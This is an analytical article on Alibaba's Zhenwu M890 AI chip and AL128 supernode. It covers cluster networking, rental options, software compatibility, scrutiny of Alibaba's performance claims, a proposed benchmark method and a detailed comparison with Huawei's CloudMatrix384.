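Alibaba's engineers have described an earlier version of HPN in detail. Two layers of switches join 15,000 chips in one unit, and each server connects to two bottom-level switches, so it stays connected if one fails. The announcements of HPN 8.0, which Alibaba Cloud introduced in September 2025, mostly give totals. BestHub's *How Alibaba Cloud’s AI Infra Predictable Network Is Redefining Large-Model Training* lists some of the hardware shown at the launch exhibition, including 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s optical modules and a device built from four Chinese chips with a capacity of 102.4 Tb/s, enough for 128 connections of 800 Gb/s.

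According to 钟, one HPN 8.0 cluster can hold 130,000 AI chips of mixed types, or about 2,000 groups of 64. China Daily reported that the previous version, HPN 7.0, could connect more than 100,000, so the maximum has grown by less than a third. The speed of each connection has doubled to 800 Gb/s, which matters more to a customer with a few hundred chips.

钟 also reports that the network can extend to a million chips. That figure probably covers several clusters joined together, because in September Alibaba Cloud gave 500,000 chips as the limit for a single cluster in its next generation.

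"Mixed types" means that different chips share a network and a pool of storage, not that one job runs well across all of them. In a training run the chips regularly wait for one another, so the slowest type limits the speed of the whole run, and an operator would normally give each job chips of one kind. Deciding which job gets which chips is a research problem. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, studies how Alibaba schedules its large production clusters, which have to serve older kinds of neural networks as well as generative AI.

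Alibaba Cloud's designers have also considered removing the scale-out network. If the cards on the data-centre network ran at 1.6 Tb/s instead of 400 Gb/s, that network could carry the traffic between domains, provided that tensor and expert parallelism stayed within each domain. This would make large public clusters simpler and small private ones cheaper. The designers have not yet settled how to keep the traffic between domains and the data-centre network's other traffic from interfering with each other.

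### Using a model or renting the chips

The simplest way to use M890s is through a ready-made model. Alibaba sells access to models through Model Studio, which it calls Bailian in China. The customer sends requests, and Alibaba Cloud decides how to divide the model among chips. Between the May launch and August, public-cloud customers could have reached an M890 supernode only through such a service, because Alibaba Cloud did not yet rent the supernodes out. Customers usually cannot tell from the answers which chips produced them, so a customer that requires Chinese chips, for example, should get a written commitment that they will be used.

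The 64-chip Lingjun M890 instance, which went on sale on 12 August 2026, was the first supernode the company offered for public rental. By then, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max were already serving users from such instances.

The first instances are in Ulanqab, as TechNode also reports. A cloud region is where the servers are, so a company in Shanghai can use servers in Ulanqab, though TechRadar took the location to mean that only users in Inner Mongolia can rent them. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so even 2,000 kilometres of cable adds only about 20 milliseconds to a round trip, which few chatbot users would notice. Customers outside China have a bigger concern, since they would have to send their data into the country.

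IT168 reported in September that Alibaba Cloud would add Zhongwei, in the Ningxia region, in the fourth quarter. No opening appears to have been reported by early December. Even with Zhongwei, the M890 would be on sale in only a small part of the company's network, which has 29 regions according to Jiang's *eCore Network Architecture and Whitebox Evolution of Alibaba’s Service-Oriented DCI Network*.

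A 64-chip minimum is a lot for many customers. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on two M890s. A renter would need enough traffic for many copies of it to fill the instance. Alibaba Cloud also rents out servers with one, two, four or eight Nvidia chips of 96 GB each, and publishes their memory speed (up to 4 TB/s) and chip-to-chip speed (900 GB/s). These servers are easier to evaluate for small and medium-sized models and leave less capacity unused. Alibaba Cloud offers a newer server type with Nvidia Blackwell chips by invitation only, with 72 GB per chip and no dedicated fast network between chips.

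Alibaba Cloud has not published a price for the M890 instance. A quoted hourly rent would not settle the matter anyway, because the cost of an answer depends on how many conversations share the chips:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

An instance running Kimi K3 on 64 chips, with a new token for each conversation every 25 milliseconds, would produce about 28 million tokens an hour when serving 192 conversations of a million tokens each. With 7,168 short conversations, it would produce about 1,030 million tokens an hour if it kept up the same pace, so the same rent would buy 37 times as many tokens.

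### SAIL and the promise of no code changes

SAIL is T-Head's software for running AI programs on Zhenwu chips. Researchers usually write models in PyTorch, a general programming framework, train large ones with tools such as Megatron-LM, and serve them with vLLM or SGLang. All of these were developed mainly on Nvidia chips, so SAIL has to supply equivalents of the Nvidia software underneath them so that the M890 can execute instructions such as "multiply these tables of numbers".

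钟 reports that all four programs work on the instance without special preparation and that customers can move their work without changing code. That is plausible for a model built entirely from PyTorch's standard operations, but much less likely for one with kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, because someone has to translate or replace them. New models often need new kernels. Alibaba Cloud announced that it had adapted the M890 to Kimi K3, so its own engineers had apparently done some of this work. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that both Alibaba Cloud and Huawei supported the model as soon as Moonshot released it openly. A company with a private model cannot count on the same help from a cloud provider.

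Code that runs can still run slowly, as the comparison of Qwen3.7-Max's kernel with T-Head's own suggested in May.

Before moving a workload, a customer has several things to settle with Alibaba Cloud or find out in a trial:

- Custom code: which parts of the program call CUDA directly, and who will rewrite them. T-Head's engineers may do it for a large customer.
- Number formats: the instance supports MXFP4, the format of Kimi K3's weights. A model in a different 4-bit format may need conversion and a new check of its accuracy.
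- Results: different kernels add numbers in different orders, so answers can change slightly. The customer should run the same test questions on the old and new systems.
- Speed: a trial should use the customer's own mix of short and long conversations, and measure the time to first token as well as total output.
- More than one instance: training a model of Kimi K3's size from scratch within months takes dozens, since six can barely hold the weights and the other data that training keeps in memory. The customer needs to know the guaranteed speed between them and whether they will be near one another.
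- Failures: whether Alibaba Cloud replaces a broken node from stock, and whether the customer pays while the instance is down.
- Leaving: PyTorch code and model weights can move to another cloud fairly easily, but kernels tuned for the M890 cannot.

IT168 reports that a customer can start an instance within minutes. For anyone with custom code, these preparations will take far longer than that.

### How many chips there are

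Alibaba said in May that it had delivered 560,000 Zhenwu chips. udn and 陳 cite a figure of more than 600,000 by the end of March from the market research company IDC, which puts T-Head second among Chinese AI chipmakers after Huawei. IDC's figure is higher even though it covers a shorter period, so Alibaba and IDC probably count different things. One of them might include chips that had left the factory but not yet reached a customer, for example. Alibaba was still giving "more than 560,000" in August, which suggests it had not updated its number.

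Both figures cover the whole Zhenwu line and end at or before the M890's launch, so most of these chips must be older models. Zhenwu chips have buyers outside Alibaba, such as China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and State Grid, but that doesn't mean those buyers have M890s.

Evidence about the M890 itself comes from IT168's September report, which ambiguously describes a 100,000-chip cluster. The report also quotes Wu Jiesheng as saying that about a hundred enterprise customers had connected in the first month or so. If each had rented one full instance, they would have used about 6,400 chips, but some may have been running trials and others may have rented several instances.

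A literal 100,000 M890s would draw 200 megawatts at the cooling limit of 2 kW each, not counting other equipment, though their real draw may be much lower. They would also need 12,500 or 25,000 switch chips, depending on how Alibaba counts link speeds, so AI chips are only one of the possible bottlenecks. Analysts at Guojin Securities, cited by 聯合新聞網, name switches, switch chips, cabinets and connectors as the main additional parts that supernodes require, and expect demand for power and cooling equipment to grow as well.

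Alibaba has not published production figures or delivery times for the M890, so it is unknown how many T-Head can get made. Alibaba plans to more than double its modular data-centre capacity in 2026, but those buildings can also hold other companies' chips.

### The Nvidia chips behind Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best-known model to run on M890s, but Moonshot reportedly trained it on Nvidia chips, many of them in Alibaba's cloud. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba provides Moonshot with about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, according to Rooprai's summary for Reuters on 31 July. Bloomberg's sources said the cluster supplies a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Reuters could not confirm the report.

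Alibaba told Reuters that the alleged supply of H200 chips, a Hopper model, was "completely groundless". The Next Web points out that this denial covers the type of chip but not the 20,000-chip arrangement. It also says outright that Moonshot trained K3 on this cluster, and that the cluster's location is unclear.

Moonshot may not have trained K3 only on Alibaba's cluster. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information's sources said that Moonshot also used newer Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese firms. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a later Bloomberg report of a contract for 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, also a Blackwell chip. At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, far fewer than in the Hopper cluster. Moonshot disputes the documents.

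If these accounts are broadly right, Nvidia chips did the training and M890s took over part of the serving. This division makes sense for a cloud company with limited access to Nvidia chips. A training run of this size occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and relies on software that engineers have spent years refining on Nvidia hardware. A serving group needs only 64 M890s, and the operator can add or remove groups as demand changes.

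The example does not rule out training such a model on M890s. Alibaba launched the chip in May and Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, so much of K3's training probably took place before M890s were available in large numbers. But there is little evidence that M890s can train one. Alibaba's own examples of training on the chip are models for self-driving cars and robots. Global Times, in the August article that carried Alibaba's statement, described Huawei's 384-chip system as the only Chinese supernode to have trained state-of-the-art models.

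US restrictions may now shift more of this work to Chinese chips. In November 2026 the United States announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Developers that lose such access will have a stronger reason to try training on M890s, if Alibaba Cloud can supply enough of them.

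## Checking the performance claims

Alibaba has published several speed gains for the M890 and the AL128, but no absolute speeds. Each gain is a ratio, so its meaning depends on the slower result used as the baseline.

### Three times the 810E

The launch texts in May said the M890 had three times the performance of the 810E, without naming a task or a number format. The claim had narrowed by August, when 钟 tied the official figure to training in areas such as self-driving and robotics, and 聯合新聞網 also described it as training performance. Models for cars and robots are usually much smaller than Kimi K3, so these tests probably depended mostly on the arithmetic speed of individual chips. They are poor evidence for how fast the M890 serves a large language model, because decode depends on memory speed and communication between chips.

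The number format could explain part of the gain. Chips typically do about twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. If Alibaba ran the M890 at 8 bits and the 810E at 16, the format alone could account for a factor of two.

Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* for the 810E show that the chip's speed also depends heavily on its software. One update made a set of routines for expert parallelism more than three times as fast on a 16-chip machine, a gain as large as the one claimed for the M890 over the 810E. Another sped up some convolutions, which are common operations in image models, by up to 33 times, and some very large ones by up to 230 times. These updates fixed unusually slow code, and few programs would have gained that much overall. But a comparison of the two chips means little unless the software version used on each is known.

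Some headlines went further and described the M890 as three times as fast as Nvidia's H20. They probably combined the claim that the M890 has three times the 810E's performance with a Chinese report, repeated by TrendForce, that the 810E's overall performance was comparable to the H20's. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba’s AI chip goes head-to-head with Nvidia H20 in state-backed benchmark demo* describes an earlier form of the H20 comparison, a chart on Chinese state television that implied parity between a T-Head chip and the H20. Combining the two comparisons is valid only if they measured the same thing, and a television chart and a training test for self-driving models almost certainly did not.

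The H20 is also an awkward baseline, because Nvidia limited its arithmetic speed to comply with US export rules but gave it fast memory, at 4 TB/s. Tripling its 16-bit arithmetic speed of 0.148 petaflops gives 0.44 petaflops, which is modest for a 2026 chip. Tripling its decode speed at the same precision would require memory running at roughly 12 TB/s, 50% faster than the Nvidia B300's. The M890 could therefore be three times as fast as the H20 in training but fall far short of that in decode. The unsourced 0.6 petaflops that Mujtaba gives under the "3x" headline does not match the claim either, because it would be four times the H20's arithmetic speed.

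### Fifty per cent more from the same chips

Alibaba Cloud's September 2025 claim is more relevant to the rack because it concerns how the chips are connected. The company wrote that the AL128 design can improve inference performance by 50% over "traditional architectures" with the same AI computing power, but it named no model, chip or test. "Traditional" probably means servers with one or eight chips, since the article later uses the word that way.

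With the same chips, a rack can gain by cutting the time they spend waiting for data, or by collecting more tokens for each expert. If shorter waits were the only difference, the arithmetic would be

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the old running time saved)

so a 50% gain means saving a third of the old running time. A large MoE model spread over many eight-chip servers could well waste that much. A model that fits inside one server has almost no such waiting to save, and its owner should expect little from the new design.

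In July 2026, 钟 reported a bigger gain, about twice the throughput of "traditional" solutions on models with 10 trillion parameters, and attributed it to Alibaba's memory-management software and routing algorithms. This baseline is similarly vague. Alibaba has not yet shown such a model running, so the figure is more likely a projection than a measurement.

### Kimi K3 before and after tuning

The Kimi K3 figures are more specific because they at least name the model and the number of chips. Alibaba Cloud, T-Head and Moonshot's Kimi team tuned the software and individual operations for 64 M890s. 凤凰网科技 reported on 28 July that this cut the time to first token by about 35% and raised decode throughput per chip 1.8-fold. The Chinese wording could also mean an increase *of* 1.8 times, to 2.8 times the old speed, but 1.8 times the old speed is more likely because Alibaba used the same construction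 in August for the M890's threefold gain over the 810E. 第一财经's *阿里云超节点、千问AI平台和阿里云百炼适配Kimi K3* (2026) describes the 35% as measured and attributes the announcement to Alibaba Cloud.

Both results compare the M890 before and after software tuning. The reports omit the actual wait times, so a 35% cut could mean a drop from 2 seconds to 1.3 or from 20 seconds to 13. They also omit prompt lengths and the number of simultaneous conversations. The results show that the first version of the software was much slower than the chips allowed, but they don't show whether the tuned version is fast.

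Software gains of this size are not unusual either. LMSYS (2026) published absolute speeds for Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips on 27 July, the day the weights came out. A single conversation ran at about 113 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead, raised this to about 423, or 3.7 times as fast. In a set-up for many users, with separate chips for prefill and decode, throughput reached 2,633 tokens per second per chip. Alibaba could have published the same three measurements for the M890.

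Reports differ on what produced the 35% figure. On 20 July, a week before Kimi K3's weights were public, 钟 reported that the M890 supernode cut inference delay by about 35% compared with traditional clusters of several machines, because less data had to travel between machines. That explanation attributes the reduction to the wiring, whereas the later reports attribute it to the tuning. Two measurements may have happened to give the same number, but it seems more likely that there was only one. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, and vLLM's developers had shown their own work on it before the weights were public, so Alibaba probably had early access too.

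The cause of the gain matters to a buyer because a gain from wiring would support the case for a 64-chip domain, while one from tuning might also be available on other machines. The 28 July account is more reliable because it names the model and the teams that did the work.

In November, Alibaba Cloud again had a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, working on the M890 supernode as soon as Moonshot released it, and checked it in both vLLM and SGLang, according to 东方财富网's *阿里云超节点Day0适配Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The announcement included no speed figures, but it is useful evidence that the software keeps up with new versions of a major model, which is a common worry with less established chips.

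### The kernel that Qwen wrote

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the Qwen team's own account of the 35-hour experiment, gives SGLang's official kernel as the slower baseline, whereas Alibaba's launch summary gives T-Head's. The Chinese announcement, as relayed by udn, referred only to the "official version", and whoever wrote the English text probably guessed wrong about whose version it was.

The SGLang kernel is written in Triton, a language whose compiler can translate the same kernel for different chips. Engineers often have to rewrite Triton code to get full speed from a particular chip. The Qwen team did not test against T-Head's own kernels, so the result is weaker evidence against those kernels than the launch summary implied. It does suggest that a customer who runs ordinary Triton code on the M890 may get a small fraction of the chip's speed, whether the cause is the code or T-Head's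 compiler.

The kernel computes attention between new tokens and a cache of up to 32,000 earlier ones. Qwen3.7-Max had the SGLang code, a task description and a script that tested each attempt, but no documentation for the chip and no example kernels. It made 1,158 calls to other programs, 432 of them to test a kernel. China AI Dispatch's *The Stack Completes* gives the progress:

| Time | Speed compared with the SGLang kernel |
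|---|---|
| First two hours | From 0.33 to 2.58 times |
| By hour 5 | 5.37 times |
| Over the next twenty hours | From 6.85 to 8.50 times |
| Hours 32 to 35 | 10 times, after another redesign |

The first working attempt was three times slower than the original. The model improved it by measuring the results and redesigning the kernel, which is real engineering on an unfamiliar chip. In the same test, GLM 5.1 reached 7.3 times the original speed, Kimi K2.6 reached 5.0, DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.3 and the older Qwen3.6-Plus 1.1. The spread suggests the models differed in skill and persistence, since some stopped early. But three models from other developers at least tripled the speed, so the original left a lot of room for improvement.

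One kernel is only part of a running model. TechNode's *Alibaba introduces Qwen3.7-Max as next-gen AI agent model* (2026) reported the result as a roughly tenfold gain in inference speed, which would be true only if the model did nothing but run this kernel. The gain for the whole model is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ 10)

where "share" is the part of the running time that the old kernel took. At 20% the whole model runs 1.22 times as fast, and at 50% it runs 1.82 times as fast. The Qwen team did not publish the share. The experiment also took place on an ordinary cloud server with M890s, so it did not test the AL128's fast network.

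### First above two trillion parameters

In August, Alibaba also called the M890 supernode the first in China to run a model with more than 2 trillion parameters. The claim seems to predate Kimi K3. 0dev's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhenwu M890 Supernode Runs 2.4-Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8 Model* links it to Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 and reports a performance gain of up to 1.5 times for agents, but gives no baseline. On 28 July, Alibaba Cloud made a similar claim for Kimi K3, about models of nearly 3 trillion parameters.

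Huawei announced around the same time that its whole Ascend 950 series and its Atlas A3 products supported Kimi K3, udn reported. This does not disprove Alibaba's claim, because "support" may mean only that the software was ready, and Alibaba may have run Qwen3.8 earlier. But if both companies had Kimi K3 working within days of its release, which was first matters little to a buyer. Alibaba also had the advantage of getting Qwen3.8 before anyone else. The claim is good evidence that 64 M890s can hold and run a very large model, but it is not evidence of their speed or cost.

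### What outsiders have measured

No independent speed measurements of the M890 seem to have been published by early December 2026. MLPerf, the industry's main set of shared AI benchmarks, also seems to have no Zhenwu results. HPCwire's *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where’s Everybody Else?* (2022) lists Alibaba among that year's submitters, so the company knows the process. Many chipmakers stay out of MLPerf, so the lack of results doesn't show that the M890 is slow.

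Reports of customer use count customers and chips but give no speeds, so they do not help check the performance claims. In August, Alibaba said that more than 650 outside customers used the M890 through its cloud and that financial companies had deployed over 100,000 chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *阿里平頭哥真武M890晶片商業化 已有650家外部客戶使用* (2026). Elsewhere, the article gives the 100,000 figure for Zhenwu chips in general, so older models probably make up much of it.

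Moonshot's kernel tests for Kimi K3 may not be outside evidence of Zhenwu performance. They covered Nvidia's H200 and a second chip that Moonshot called only a "GPGPU from an alternative vendor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3*. The second chip could be a Zhenwu or one of several others.

### A test that would settle the matter

The most useful figure would be tokens per second per chip, with the model, the precision and each user's waiting time held fixed. The waiting time matters because an operator can always raise total output by serving more people at once, each more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · GPU 对比* shows how much this changes a comparison. It runs the same 4-bit model on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and AMD's MI355X, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000:

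| Speed for each user | GB200 NVL72, tokens/s per chip | MI355X, tokens/s per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tokens/s | 9,584 | 1,571 | 6.1 |
| 78 tokens/s | 8,360 | 767 | 10.9 |
| 115 tokens/s | 5,562 | 288 | 19.3 |

A seller could truthfully advertise a sixfold or a nineteenfold advantage from this one test.

Throughput also depends on the type of request. In another test, SemiAnalysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents, where most of each request is already in the cache. In that test, Nvidia's older H200 produces 5,534 tokens per second per chip at 87 tokens per second for each user. This result is not comparable with the table above, because reading tokens from a cache takes much less computation than processing them anew.

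MLPerf specifies other details of a test. An MLPerf entry in NVIDIA's *AI Inference* lists the model (DeepSeek R1), the number of chips (72 GB200s), the software, the questions and the required accuracy. The result was 486,141 tokens per second, or about 6,750 per chip. This result is from the "offline" category, which has no limit on waiting time, so it doesn't show how quickly the system would respond to a user.

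For the M890, Kimi K3 is the obvious model to test. SemiAnalysis already has a benchmark page for it, and the M890 supports the 4-bit format of its public weights. A fair test would fix or report the following:

- Hardware: one 64-chip Lingjun instance, with the output divided by all 64 chips, including any that do only prefill.
- Precision and accuracy: the original 4-bit weights, and a fixed set of questions to check that faster kernels have not made the answers worse. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Precision Comparisons* has 46 pairs of results for the same chip and model at different precisions, so the effect is easy to look up for other chips.
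- Requests: one set of short chats and one of long agent sessions, with the share of tokens that come from the cache. Tokens read and tokens written need separate totals.
- Delay: a limit on the time to first token, and output per chip at several speeds for each user, such as 20, 40 and 80 tokens per second.
- Software: the versions of SAIL and the serving program, and whether speculative decoding is on.
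- Power: the consumption of the chips, hosts, switches and cooling during the run.
- Price: the rent for the instance, converted into a cost per million tokens.

A second run could test the wiring separately from the chips. Kimi K3 fits on 16 M890s, so the tester could compare four separate groups of 16 with one group of 64, using the same chips and requests. Someone with a full AL128 could compare two groups of 64 with one of 128 in the same way, to find out whether the larger group improves performance in practice.

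A renter could do most of these checks without Alibaba's help. Alibaba Cloud's *在PAI-EAS上使用PPU部署模型服务* includes a script that loads T-Head chips with different numbers of simultaneous requests. The script caps prompts at 450 tokens and answers at 3,000, so the renter would need to change those settings to imitate agent workloads. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips from several makers, describes how to measure the time to first token separately from the delay for each later token. It estimates energy use by assuming that a chip draws its peak power throughout the run, so its estimates will often be too high. A renter would still depend on Alibaba Cloud for the power use of the whole rack.

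## Comparing it with Huawei's Ascend systems

Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, made the opposite choice to Alibaba on most of the design questions that shaped the AL128. Its CloudMatrix384 spreads 384 chips over 16 racks and connects them through optical fibre and two levels of switches. According to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, by Huawei's Eric Xu (2025), it is the cloud version of the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which launched in March 2025. Huawei has published absolute speeds for the system.

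### How CloudMatrix384 connects 384 chips

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), whose authors are mostly Huawei staff, describes the system's hardware. Each server has eight Ascend 910C chips, four host processors and seven switch chips. Twelve computing racks hold four servers each, for a total of 48 servers and 384 AI chips. Another four racks contain only switches.

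Huawei calls the fast network Unified Bus. It consists of seven separate planes, and each of a server's seven switch chips belongs to one of them. A plane also has 16 upper-level switch chips with 48 ports each, one port for every server. Suppose a chip sends data to a chip in another server:

1. The sending chip passes the data to the switch chips in its own server.
2. Each of those has 16 links upwards, one to every upper-level switch chip in its plane, and sends its share of the data over them.
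3. The upper-level switch chips forward the data to the receiving server's switch chip in the same plane.
4. That switch chip delivers it.

Data sent between two AI chips passes through three switch chips, or one if both AI chips are in the same server. The network is non-blocking because the links that leave a server can carry as much data as the links inside it.

This takes 336 switch chips in the servers and another 112 in the switch racks, with 5,376 links joining the two levels. By the estimate from T-Head's published speeds, 384 M890s would need only 48 or 96 switch chips, though each of those probably has more capacity than one of Huawei's. The M890s would also form six separate domains instead of one.

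Huawei's 192 host processors are on the fast network too, so an AI chip can read the memory of any host in the system. Zuo and colleagues use that memory as a shared store for KV caches and model weights. The AL128's hosts are outside the fast network.

Training can also use the hosts' memory, but the network added little benefit in the one published test. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, kept part of the training data in host memory and fetched it using spare capacity on the links between AI chips. On up to eight chips, this shortened each training step by up to 20.7% compared with DeepSpeed, a standard training program. The gain was at most 4% over their earlier method, which did not use the spare links.

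### The two systems side by side

| | M890 in the AL128 design | CloudMatrix384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the whole system | 128 in one double-width rack | 384 in 16 racks |
| Chips per single rack width | 64 | 32 in a computing rack, 24 averaged over all racks |
| Chips per fast domain | 64 | 384 |
| Memory per chip | 144 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory per domain | 9.2 TB | 49.2 TB |
| Memory speed per chip | Not published | 3.2 TB/s |
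| Link speed per chip, one direction | 800 or 400 GB/s, depending on Alibaba's convention | Nearly 400 GB/s |
| Switch levels | 1 | 2 |
| Delay between two chips | Under 150 nanoseconds, conditions not stated | 0.7 microseconds within a server, 2.1 between servers |
| 16-bit arithmetic per chip | Not published | About 0.78 petaflops |
| Number formats below 16 bits | 8-bit and 4-bit | 8-bit integers |
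| Power | Not published for the M890; the rack can supply 350 kW | Not established |

Alibaba gives the M890's link speed as 800 GB/s, but it may count bandwidth differently from Huawei. Eric Xu said that Huawei's next chip would have 2 TB/s of link bandwidth, 2.5 times as much as the 910C, which makes 800 GB/s for the 910C. But *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several Huawei co-authors, puts the 910C's bandwidth at nearly 400 GB/s, so Huawei's larger figure probably adds both directions together. If Alibaba also adds both directions, the two chips have about the same link speed. If its figure covers only one direction, the M890 is about twice as fast.

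Hu and colleagues also measured how the second level of switches affects performance. Between servers, the delay was 1.4 microseconds longer than within a server, and the bandwidth was 12% lower, falling from 170 to 150 GB/s. Zuo and colleagues had reported less than 1 microsecond of added delay and a bandwidth loss of under 3%. The two papers may have used different transfer sizes, but the newer measurements are the safer basis for planning.

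Alibaba's 150 nanoseconds is not directly comparable with these delays. Two chips in the same Huawei server are also one switch apart, but the delay between them is 0.7 microseconds, nearly five times Alibaba's figure. It seems more likely that the companies measured different things, such as a round trip and a one-way trip, than that T-Head's switch is five times as fast.

The gap between Huawei's own two delays, 1.4 microseconds, is more useful. It is nearly five times the 300-nanosecond limit for two more switches inferred from Alibaba's figure, probably because of the optical equipment and the return trip. With that added to each of the 188 crossings per token in Qwen3-235B, the total delay would grow by about a quarter of a millisecond, or 2.6% of a 10-millisecond target. Alibaba Cloud's objection to a second switching level is therefore stronger than its own numbers implied, but most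 services could tolerate the delay.

### Per chip, per rack, per domain and per watt

The M890's known specifications are slightly better than those of a single 910C. It has 12.5% more memory, and it can calculate directly with the 4-bit numbers that Kimi K3 uses. Storing Kimi K3's weights at 8 bits on the 910C would take at least 26 chips, compared with 13 M890s at 4 bits. Software can also store 4-bit weights on the 910C and expand them before each multiplication, which saves memory but takes time. The chips' arithmetic speeds can't yet be compared, because Alibaba has no figure comparable to the 0.78 petaflops that Xu and colleagues list for the 910C.

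Alibaba's advantage is much bigger per rack. The AL128 fits 64 chips into one rack width, while CloudMatrix384 averages 24, assuming Huawei's racks are of ordinary width. Three AL128s hold 384 chips in six rack widths, while CloudMatrix384 needs 16 for the same number. The three AL128s also have more total memory, at 55.3 TB.

A Huawei domain has six times as many chips on its fast network as an M890 domain, and 5.3 times as much memory. A customer who runs one model on 32 chips gains little from this, but a model that needs 100 chips does not fit in a single M890 domain.

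The two systems can't be compared per watt without knowing how much power each draws when running the same model, but figures for Huawei's next design give some indication of how much power the optics use. In a system of 4,096 chips, Huawei saved more than 550 kW by replacing 40,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 units of a new type, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That is about 134 watts per AI chip. The AL128 uses copper inside its domains, so it needs no power for optical modules there. But an AI chip can draw up to 2 kW in Alibaba's rack, so differences in chip efficiency could easily outweigh this saving.

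### What Huawei measured when it served DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the 384 chips. They compressed the model to 8-bit integers, and its accuracy on 16 benchmarks was close to that of DeepSeek's own service.

Decode ran on 160 chips. A 910C has two processor dies in one package, so there were 320 dies, and each held one expert from every layer. For each layer, 256 dies held different experts, 32 held extra copies of busy ones, and 32 held copies of an expert that every token uses. The other 96 chips did prefill, in six groups of 16.

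The decode results depend heavily on how long each user may wait for a token:

| Limit per token | Prompt and answer, in tokens | Conversations per chip | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,024 and 1,024 | 128 | 2,733 |
| 50 ms | 2,048 and 256 | 112 | 2,360 |
| 50 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 96 | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 24 | 974 |
| 15 ms | 4,096 and 256 | 8 | 538 |

With the same prompts, tightening the limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds cuts output by 72%. Much of the drop comes from each expert receiving fewer tokens. At 96 conversations per chip, the 160 chips handle 15,360 conversations, and each of the 256 experts receives about 480 tokens per step. At eight conversations per chip, each expert receives about 40, well below the 128 or so that *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* gives as efficient.

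All five results assume that the system predicts one extra token at each step and that 70% of these predictions are right. If only 50% were right, each step would produce 1.5 tokens instead of 1.7, and output would fall by about 12%.

The results also count only the decode chips. Averaged over all 256 chips, the 1,943 tokens per second becomes 1,214. In prefill, each chip read 5,655 tokens per second from prompts of 4,096 tokens. The paper's abstract gives 6,688, but that is a projection that assumes every expert gets an equal share of the work. The authors tested the two phases separately. Without reuse of cached prompts, 96 prefill chips could supply about 130 such prompts per second. At that rate, the decode chips would be fully busy only if answers averaged about 2,300 tokens. That length is plausible for R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, but the test used 256-token answers.

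Each 910C produced fewer tokens per second than Nvidia's older H100, which reached 2,172 in a published SGLang test, though the H100's answers came somewhat more slowly. Zuo and colleagues emphasise output per unit of peak arithmetic speed, on which the 910C leads by 17%. That measure suits a paper about using the hardware well, but a customer who pays by the chip will care more about output per chip.

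The tests also give indirect evidence that the fast network works. A common technique splits the conversations into two batches, so the chips can process one batch while data for the other is in transit. The developers of SGLang reported a 35% gain from this technique on Nvidia servers joined by an ordinary cluster network. On CloudMatrix384, it raised decode output by only 6% to 9%, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the shorter waits for data.

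Huawei Cloud uses the same hardware to serve DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and other models to paying customers. Huawei's xDeepServe paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reports a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 milliseconds per token. The usual target in production is 35 milliseconds per token, with the first token in under two seconds. Throughput in production is probably well below the peak, judging by the drop in throughput between 50 and 30 milliseconds in Zuo and colleagues' tests.

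Alibaba has published no comparable results for the M890. Huawei's results also come from the seller, but they are specific enough that a customer with access to the machine could repeat them.

### The software decides how much speed is left

Even on CloudMatrix384, the standard software left a large part of the network's speed unused. Hu and colleagues studied Huawei's communication library, which moves data between chips. The library normally copies data into a separate area of memory, sends it to a similar area on the other chip, and copies it again to its final place. These copies take time and occupy memory that the model could otherwise use.

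Their replacement, StrataCL, lets other chips read a program's data where it already is. The receiving chips first need the data's location in memory. Setting this up just before each transfer would cause a delay, so StrataCL does it in the background as soon as the program reserves the memory, usually seconds before the first transfer. It also divides transfers more evenly among a chip's processor cores, so a few slow transfers do not hold up the rest.

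The authors compared three arrangements for the dispatch step of a mixture-of-experts layer, with experts spread over 32 processors:

| Network and software | Effective speed per processor |
|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards with DeepEP, a widely used library | 61 GB/s |
| Unified Bus with Huawei's standard library | 98 GB/s |
| Unified Bus with StrataCL | 130 GB/s |

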